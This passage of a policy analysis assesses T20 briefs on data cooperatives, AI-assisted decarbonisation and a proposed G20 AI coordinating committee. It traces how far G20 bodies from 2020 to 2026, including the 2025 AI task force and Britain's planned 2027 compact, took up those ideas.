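They also discussed risks that the brief had barely touched. Members need strong anonymisation if they are to share data widely. Democratic decisions get harder as membership grows, and a cooperative that works across borders has to follow several sets of rules. They concluded that cooperatives don't solve every problem and would work best combined with other models. One of these is the data trust, in which trustees have a legal duty to the people whose data they manage but don't necessarily answer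 to them through a vote.

The comparison with other approaches is less convincing because it sets their problems against the ideals of cooperatives. The authors criticised top-down regulation because it can stifle innovation, and multistakeholder bodies because they can marginalise weaker participants. They then described cooperatives mostly by their principles of equal voice, openness and solidarity, although a real cooperative can have low turnout or a dominant faction.

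*Unlocking the Power of Digital Commons* criticises the EU's Data Governance Act for lacking explicit support for cooperative models, though its authors had earlier cited the same Act on how data cooperatives can help individuals negotiate the terms of data processing. Perhaps they meant that the Act recognises cooperatives but doesn't fund or promote them, a narrower complaint that would be more useful to a G20 government.

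### Intelligent decarbonisation

Jelinek and colleagues began the climate brief with the need to coordinate the sectors that would run on renewable electricity. Replacing fossil fuels means powering transport, heating and much of industry this way, so all these sectors draw on the same grid, while its supply varies with wind and sunshine.

In the brief, Jelinek and colleagues proposed combining AI with cyber-physical systems, in which software monitors and controls physical equipment. They called this combination "intelligent decarbonisation". Sensors measure the equipment's current state, software calculates a response, and actuators such as valves, switches and motors carry it out. The sensors then measure the effect, and the cycle repeats. AI improves the software by forecasting demand, adjusting the controls and choosing between options.

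One of their cases is a project to reduce costs and emissions in the district heating network of Pirmasens, a town in Germany. The brief gives it a single line, so the following is a simplified, invented version of how a system of this kind could work:

1. Sensors report the temperature of the water in the pipes, and a forecasting model combines this with the weather. It predicts that the town will need 30 megawatt-hours (MWh) of heat between six and nine in the morning.
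2. Another forecast shows plenty of wind power at two in the morning but very little at seven.
3. The software switches on a large heat pump at two and stores the hot water in a tank. If the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, it uses 10 MWh, ignoring losses.
4. At six, valves release the hot water. Sensors check whether the buildings are warm enough, and the model uses any error to correct its next forecast.

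A gas boiler would have burned about 33 MWh of gas for the same heat and emitted nearly seven tonnes of carbon dioxide. The heat pump and the wind turbines account for most of the avoided emissions, and a simple timer that runs the pump every night would achieve part of the rest. AI contributes the difference between good timing and average timing, a much smaller saving that is probably still worth having.

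The same approach extends to other sectors. Software could charge electric cars when power is plentiful, and factories could shift energy use to match supply. Jelinek and colleagues also listed maintaining power equipment before it fails, reducing construction waste, and matching irrigation to soil conditions. They saw potential in linking sectors too. For example, parked cars and a heating network could respond to the same forecast.

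The evidence for these claims is rather thin. The authors reported that projects using AI and cyber-physical systems cut emissions substantially more, and at lower cost, than conventional approaches. Their source was a 2022 book edited by two of them, Oliver Inderwildi and Markus Kraft. The brief names over a dozen cases but doesn't give the tonnes saved or the cost for any of them, so readers can't check the comparison from the brief itself.

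### The five climate recommendations

1. Create a G20 Intelligent Decarbonisation Action Initiative to set shared goals, align policy across the G20's working groups and run pilot projects.
2. Build a toolbox of standards, use cases, training and regulatory guidance, including advice on limiting the energy and water that AI uses.
3. Encourage public-private partnerships for research in particular sectors.
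4. Set up an initiative to help countries in the Global South develop and use the technology, with money, technical assistance and training.
5. Establish a G20 coordinating committee for trustworthy and sustainable AI, to work with the UN, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI.

The pilots and the toolbox look the most practical. A few governments could start them without waiting for others, and well-measured pilots would supply the numbers the brief lacks.

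### The warning about technology

Jelinek and colleagues were careful not to present AI as a solution to climate change. They argued that technology had dominated climate policy since the UN climate panel's first report in 1990, with limited success. They said "technology solutionism" oversimplified the problem, because existing technologies, institutions and economic expansion lock societies into a path that new inventions alone can't change. They also expected some optimisations to backfire. In the heating example, residents might turn up the thermostat if heat became cheaper.

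They also saw a dilemma for regulators. A technology is easier to regulate early, before its consequences are clear, but by the time they are clear it is often too entrenched to change. The authors favoured regulating early without stifling innovation. This advice is sensible but does little to help a government decide on any particular rule.

The brief also raised concerns about AI's own footprint. It put the digital sector's share of global greenhouse gas emissions at between 1.8% and 3.9%, possibly more than aviation's, and predicted that the footprint would grow considerably. Later electricity figures support that prediction. In *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), Enlit World reported International Energy Agency findings that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and that their use was still growing fast.

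The electricity figure doesn't convert directly into the brief's percentages, because those cover the whole digital sector and the emissions from a terawatt-hour depend on how a country generates its power. But the growth makes it a more serious omission that the brief doesn't compare the emissions AI might save with the emissions it causes. The software for a heating network may also need very little computing compared with AI in general. A G20 programme could therefore meet its own goals while AI's total emissions kept rising.

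Jelinek, Bhave and colleagues published a longer version, *International Collaboration*, in an IEEE engineering journal in 2024. It describes the T20 brief as a condensed version of the paper, though two of the brief's 12 authors, Minal Pathak and Shreya Some, are not listed on it. The abstract repeats the warning about technological solutions and mentions factors that slow the move to carbon neutrality. To show that the proposal is urgent, it claims that the world had achieved only 12% of the UN's development goals.

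### Sector programmes and the committee

Both 2023 briefs focus more on programmes for particular sectors than the 2020 proposal did. Training for small firms or a pilot in a heating network doesn't require the United States and China to agree on the risks of AI, and a country holding the G20 presidency could start one within its year. The cooperatives brief doesn't propose a central AI body.

The fifth recommendation of the climate brief, however, is essentially the 2020 committee with a climate mandate added. Jelinek and his new co-authors gave the committee three tasks: guiding the move to a fair, low-carbon digital economy, reducing the risks of AI, and cutting the emissions of AI and cyber-physical systems. They described it in a few lines of a table and left out the forum that the 2020 brief had offered as an easier first step. So Jelinek still supported central coordination, but he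 placed it last, after easier requests. This may have been better tactics, but it did not solve the problem of reaching consensus.

### Digital sovereignty and data sovereignty

The 2020 brief warned that uncoordinated digital sovereignty could turn into "digital nationalism". Three years later, the cooperatives brief defended data sovereignty, which it said small communities were losing and needed to recover. Jelinek's book from the same year helps to explain how he reconciled these seemingly conflicting positions.

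*The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Jelinek, 2023) compares today's policies with the era of telephone monopolies. Jelinek summarised the history in a blog post for the Hertie School. According to *From Past to Future*, national monopolies ran telecommunications for about 120 years with the support of the International Telecommunication Union. Five large operators, including AT&T and British Telecom, led research and exported their own technology, while poorer countries struggled to develop their own industries. Liberalisation in the 1980s and 1990s brought competition and common standards. Governments are now taking back control, mainly because of rivalry and security fears. The trap in the title is that each country's attempt to protect itself could bring back closed systems and divide the world again.

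Jelinek didn't reject sovereignty itself. He traced it to the UN Charter's principles of self-determination and independence, and he thought poor countries often need a period of protection to develop. His main example was China, which had fewer than two million telephones in 1978 and later led the world in mobile networks. He credited this rise to state research, required technology transfer from foreign firms, and competition among domestic companies such as Huawei and ZTE, both of which had employed him. The construction article he co-wrote likewise calls digital sovereignty a legitimate response to concentrated digital power, and sees the danger in "the line separating sovereignty from nationalism and protectionism".

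On this reading, the 2020 and 2023 briefs are consistent in principle because both combine local control with common rules. States would keep their own laws but coordinate them through the G20, and firms would keep their own data but share it through a federation platform. The proposals differ mainly in enforcement, since a cooperative can bind its members through its statutes and a national law on cooperatives, whereas the G20 has no power to bind anyone.

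Bühler and colleagues defined data sovereignty as the right of "individuals, organisations or governments" to control their data, a definition that overlooks possible conflicts between the three. *Unlocking the Power of Digital Commons* starts from a different definition, under which data is subject to the laws of the place where somebody collects, processes or stores it, giving power mainly to the state. The article also endorses the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their communities, which may bring them into conflict with the state.

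Suppose farmers on both sides of a border form a data cooperative and vote to pool their soil records, and one of the two governments then bans the export of agricultural data. By exercising its own sovereignty, the government has taken away the farmers'. *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* notes that critics have called digital sovereignty disguised protectionism. The farmers might well agree, but the government could reply that it was protecting a strategic resource from foreign companies. Jelinek would presumably say that the two governments should negotiate a common rule. He didn't offer a test for deciding which of them was being nationalist, and neither 2023 brief contains one.

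## What the T20 and the G20 took up, 2020 to 2026

The G20 has not created the committee that Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach proposed. The closest equivalents are a working group on the digital economy, which G20 ministers set up in 2021, and a task force on AI that South Africa ran during its 2025 presidency. The United States argued against any new AI bodies during its 2026 presidency. Britain hopes to broker a global agreement on AI when it takes over in 2027.

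A later G20 text that repeated something distinctive from one of the briefs, such as the committee's name or its six criteria for success, would be good evidence of influence. Most G20 texts on AI share only a general idea with Jelinek's work, and the resemblance usually has a simpler explanation. Often the OECD had written the idea down first, or the presidency had already chosen the subject.

Even shared wording may not show influence. In the G20 (2021) declaration from Trieste, digital ministers listed "strategic foresight", one of the CCGAI's four main features, among the methods that help regulators keep up with technology. But they were describing what governments already did at home, and in the same passage they credited the OECD's continuing work on agile regulation. The phrase is common in policy writing, so the ministers could have taken it from many other sources.

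### The Saudi presidency in 2020

The 2020 brief came too late for that year's main G20 meeting on digital policy. Digital ministers met on 22 July, and the brief's reference list includes web pages last accessed on 10 August. Officials might have seen an earlier draft, but nothing in the ministers' text suggests they did.

In the G20 (2020) declaration from the July meeting, ministers reaffirmed the 2019 AI Principles, and each country committed to advance them "in accordance with national priorities". An annex gave examples of national AI policies, which the Saudi presidency had collected with the OECD's support. It put different governments' approaches side by side, which is a little like the work that Jelinek and his co-authors wanted an observatory to do. However, the governments chose their own examples, and the aim wasn't to find conflicts between their rules. Few of the policies were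 old enough to evaluate.

After July, the leaders' declaration was the main text left to influence. The T20 presented its communiqué to the Saudi foreign minister on 1 November, according to Saudi Gazette's *T20 stresses education in era of digital innovation must be inclusive*, and the leaders met three weeks later. The chair of T20 Saudi Arabia summarised the AI recommendation in one sentence, which said the T20 wanted the G20 to back "the construction of norms and standards" for new challenges to the global economy, such as AI and cyberspace.

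According to Jelinek's biographies, the 2020 brief was part of this communiqué or contributed to it, and the summary gives this some support. Like the brief, the summary groups AI with cyberspace and treats both as matters for international action. But the T20 wanted the G20 to help build norms and standards, whereas Jelinek and colleagues thought that normative frameworks for AI were already multiplying quickly, and their committee would not have issued new instruments. The chair's sentence also doesn't mention a committee or forum, though the full communiqué may have gone further. "Contributed to" may well be true in the modest sense that the brief was one of several papers behind a broad recommendation.

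At least one other paper could also deserve the credit. *Managing the Transition to a Multi-Stakeholder Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Abdala, Ortega and Pomares (2020), was written for the same T20 task force and also built on the G20's 2019 commitments. They wanted AI to be governable and interoperable, so that it would reduce inequalities without creating new divides.

The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020) has one sentence on AI. In it, the leaders promised to keep promoting "multi-stakeholder discussions" on innovation and a human-centred approach to AI, and took note of the national examples from July. The ministers had already used the same phrase in July, so probably neither Jelinek nor Abdala and her co-authors should get credit for the sentence, although its wording is closer to theirs than to his.

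AI had little chance of more attention that year. Warren (2020), in *The 2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Commitments*, counted 107 commitments in the leaders' declaration, including three on the digital economy and 14 on health. But leaders were open to new bodies, since they welcomed a Global Innovation Hub for health care that countries could join voluntarily. A voluntary AI forum like the CFGAI would not have been unusual.

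In the same declaration, leaders endorsed a "Riyadh InfraTech Agenda" on using technology in infrastructure. Jelinek co-wrote a T20 brief on infratech the following year, after the G20 had already taken up the subject. Comparing subjects without checking dates could easily get the direction of influence wrong.

### The 2021 working group

On 5 August 2021, the G20's digital ministers turned the Digital Economy Task Force, which Germany's presidency had created in 2017, into a Digital Economy Working Group. They cited the "increasing and permanent role of the digital economy" as the reason and attached terms of reference.

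Under these terms, the country holding the presidency chairs the group and works closely with the previous and next presidencies, the other two members of the Troika. The presidency draws up the agenda each year, but the members must approve it by consensus. The group meets at least twice a year and reports annually to leaders, ministers and sherpas. Members review its terms and status every three years, so it is more secure than a task force but not quite permanent.

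The working group partly resembles the 2020 proposal. The CCGAI would also have rotated its leadership yearly, made decisions by consensus, and had links to engagement groups and international organisations. Like the CCGAI, the working group has to avoid duplicating the work of other G20 bodies. Jelinek and his co-authors had asked for more continuity in how the G20 handled digital questions, and the working group provided a little.

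The differences are larger. The working group covers the whole digital economy, and AI is only one of the subjects a presidency can choose. Its mandate is to share information and seek an understanding on policies. The terms give it no staff of its own, no observatory and no duty to warn about risks. Engagement groups "may be invited" to express their views, and the terms single out only the B20, the business group. Jelinek and colleagues had wanted formal access for civil society and worried that the B20 would defend its privileged position.

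The working group is closer to the CFGAI, the voluntary forum proposed as a first step, which would also have been a regular discussion with few obligations. But the CFGAI was meant to design and test a future committee, and the working group has no such purpose.

The brief can't have started the change from task force to working group, because the ministers had already welcomed "continued discussion" of it in July 2020. A year later they traced that discussion to the Saudi presidency. Jelinek and colleagues told the G20 to build on its digital declarations from 2016 to 2019, but didn't mention the July 2020 declaration or the planned working group. This was a missed opportunity, because a standing group on digital policy would have been an obvious home for their forum.

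The T20 came closer to the idea of a permanent body in the same year, when T20 Italy suggested that the G20 set up a "Sustainable Technology Board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. The FSB is a good model because it has a permanent secretariat and a narrow remit, and G20 leaders routinely give it work. In 2020, for example, they asked it to monitor progress on cheaper cross-border payments and report back every year.

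The suggestion takes up one sentence in a recommendation about foreign investment in the digital economy. The board was meant to promote cooperation over new technologies and ease "techno-competition" between countries. This overlaps with the CCGAI's purpose, but the recommendation doesn't mention AI or cite Jelinek, and the idea could have come from asking what worked in finance. The G20 didn't create the board.

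### The 2023 proposals

G20 ministers endorsed the general ideas behind both 2023 briefs two years before Jelinek and his co-authors published them. The Trieste declaration included an annex on helping small firms adopt AI. The annex suggested schemes, tailored to particular industries, for small firms to share data with each other and with large companies. It also suggested prizes and challenges to encourage innovation. Bühler, Jelinek and their co-authors later recommended much the same to the G20, including an entrepreneurship challenge with prizes.

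They added ownership by the members. A data-sharing scheme run by a ministry or a large manufacturer could fit the Trieste annex without giving small firms any control over the scheme.

The climate brief also had a precedent. In 2021 ministers agreed that digital technology could improve energy efficiency and reduce the use of materials, but that some of it uses a lot of energy and can harm the environment. Jelinek and his co-authors developed both points much further and proposed specific programmes.

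The New Delhi leaders' declaration of September 2023, published three months after the briefs, didn't take up these additions. Leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles, supported further discussion of international AI governance, and promised to promote responsible AI for the UN's development goals. They didn't mention data cooperatives, set up a programme for using AI to cut emissions, or propose a coordinating committee. The promise about development goals loosely matches the climate brief, but the brief noted that G20 leaders had already recognised AI's potential in this area.

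G20 leaders welcomed a framework for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments, and an Indian plan for an online repository of such systems. The cooperatives brief had appeared in the T20 task force on digital public infrastructure, but the T20 had organised that task force around a priority of the Indian government. The think tanks therefore took the theme from the presidency, and the brief fitted its proposal to it.

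### South Africa's task force on AI

South Africa's presidency was the first to give AI its own G20 task force. The task force covered AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, and met in Cape Town on 30 September 2025. The chair's statement from that meeting, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), can be compared fairly directly with the CCGAI.

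| Feature | CCGAI, as proposed in 2020 | G20 task force, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Coordinate the bodies that govern AI | Discuss AI policy, data governance and development |
| Participants | Heads of government and non-state representatives | G20 members, guest countries and invited organisations |
| Duration | Permanent, with a charter | Part of one presidency, with no successor named |
| Monitoring | Its own observatory and early warnings | Workshops, and toolkits from outside organisations |
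| Conflicting rules | Identify conflicts and gaps | Encourage alignment "where appropriate" |
| Outside voices | A separate secretariat for civil society and non-members | Thanks to civil society and engagement groups, with no formal channel |
| Results | Recommendations and plans, by consensus if possible | A chair's statement |
| Enforcement | None | None |

The task force shared the 2020 brief's aim of giving developing countries a meaningful part in AI governance. It also affirmed countries' right to regulate AI for themselves while acknowledging the need for global cooperation, a balance Jelinek had recommended for years. But G20 members would try to strike that balance in almost any text on AI, because they would refuse to sign away their right to regulate.

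A chair's statement is also a weak result, because the chair issues it to describe a meeting and it doesn't need every member's agreement, as a ministers' declaration does. The Cape Town statement mostly reports what "the meeting" noted or welcomed. In a few places it uses "we", including in a promise to promote access to computing power in African countries, and it is unclear who was making that promise. In November the United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg. Jelinek and his co-authors had chosen the G20 for its influence on international policy, which is probably weaker when the group's largest economy stays away.

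The task force had some institutional results. UNESCO set up a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI policies that respect human rights. This is close to the help desk that Jelinek and colleagues had wanted, although UNESCO runs it rather than the G20. The African Union and the presidency also developed an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the African Union and the G20. Both could outlast the task force because other organisations have taken responsibility for them. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so this may be a more realistic way for it to build institutions than a chartered committee under the leaders.

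The statement also slightly resembles the data cooperatives brief. An annex mentions local and regional data pools, data sharing with civil society, and a level playing field for smaller firms, but not members owning the pools or voting on their use.

### Who writes for the G20

The task force's statement also shows a more direct route into G20 documents than a T20 brief. The African Union, the think tank Research ICT Africa and a UN office for digital technology wrote an annex on data governance priorities for the task force. UNESCO supplied a toolkit and an issue brief. The OECD did similar work in 2020, when it wrote the background report on national AI policies. Presidencies call such organisations knowledge partners. Officials ask these partners for text, whereas T20 authors write briefs without knowing whether officials will want them.

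The T20 has tried to narrow this gap. In T20 South Africa's *T20 Communiqué 2025* (2025), the organisers wrote that they had followed Brazil's example and prioritised regular, direct contact between think tanks and policymakers. They also called on the G20 to address digital inequality and the infrastructure needed for "equitable data governance". The G20 task force used similar language about equitable AI. It would be very hard to say which group took the language from the other, because think tanks and officials were talking all year and one think tank was writing for the task force itself.

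Jelinek's results look ordinary for the T20. The T20 published so many briefs in Brazil's round that most authors could expect at best a phrase in the communiqué. In the year of the CCGAI proposal, leaders made only three commitments on the whole digital economy. Proposals that got into a communiqué could still fail, as Italy's technology board shows.

The G20 is also slow to accept proposals like Jelinek's. Ministers can welcome a collection of policy examples without giving anything up, and they did so in 2020 and 2021. A permanent committee would have cost money and given other countries a say in how each member's rules fitted with everyone else's. Such a proposal would probably fail more often than the average T20 recommendation, even when well argued.

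### Miami and Manchester

The United States, which took over the G20 presidency from South Africa, opposed the whole approach. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, described a two-day meeting in North Carolina that opened on 1 September. Before the meeting, a White House official announced that the United States would urge G20 members not to set up new institutions for governing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

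The American position rules out the CCGAI almost by definition. It would also rule out most weaker versions, since even an observatory with no powers is a new institution. As Stan pointed out, the G20 couldn't create a regulator anyway, but national governments cite its language when they act at home. An agreed sentence against new oversight bodies could therefore somewhat weaken later proposals.

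In the same week, the chair of the FSB told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. This is the kind of early warning about direct threats that the committee proposed in the 2020 brief was meant to give. It came from an existing body, which suggests that specialised institutions can do part of the committee's work in their own fields. No institution has the same role for the G20 on AI in hospitals or power grids.

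Ceballos (2026) reported in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* that the leaders' summit is due there on 14 and 15 December 2026. Local experts expect AI to be a major topic. Expectations for the G20 as an institution are lower. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who thought the United States had hollowed out the agenda. Brozus (2026), in the full title of *Finale in Miami*, a paper for the German think tank SWP, called the American G20 presidency "disruptive".

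Britain's plans for 2027 go in the other direction. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister wanted to broker a global AI agreement and was presenting Britain as a neutral mediator. On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His planned "Manchester Compact" would cover incident reporting, independent safety checks, and people's ability to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) announced that the leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

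Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach wanted the CCGAI to be a permanent body that would not write new rules, while Britain's Compact is a proposed set of commitments with, so far, no body to oversee them. The concerns have also changed, since none of the brief's seven agenda themes was about keeping control of AI systems, although one covered accidental failures. There is no sign that the British plan draws on the brief, and the events of 2026 gave Burnham plenty of other reasons to propose it.

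Still, the plan will test one of the brief's main arguments, that middle powers have a strong interest in multilateral cooperation on AI and would push for it. Britain can put the Compact on the agenda, but it will then need the agreement of the United States, which will also be in the Troika in 2027 as the previous G20 president. If the working group's 2021 terms still apply, Britain would have to consult the United States even on the group's agenda for the year.

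The G20 might agree on principles alone, because each country could interpret human control in its own way. Incident reporting would be harder, because someone has to receive the reports, compare them and decide what to publish, and the G20 has no staff to do it. Britain could give the work to the OECD or another existing organisation, as South Africa did with UNESCO, or propose a small observatory much like the one in the 2020 brief.
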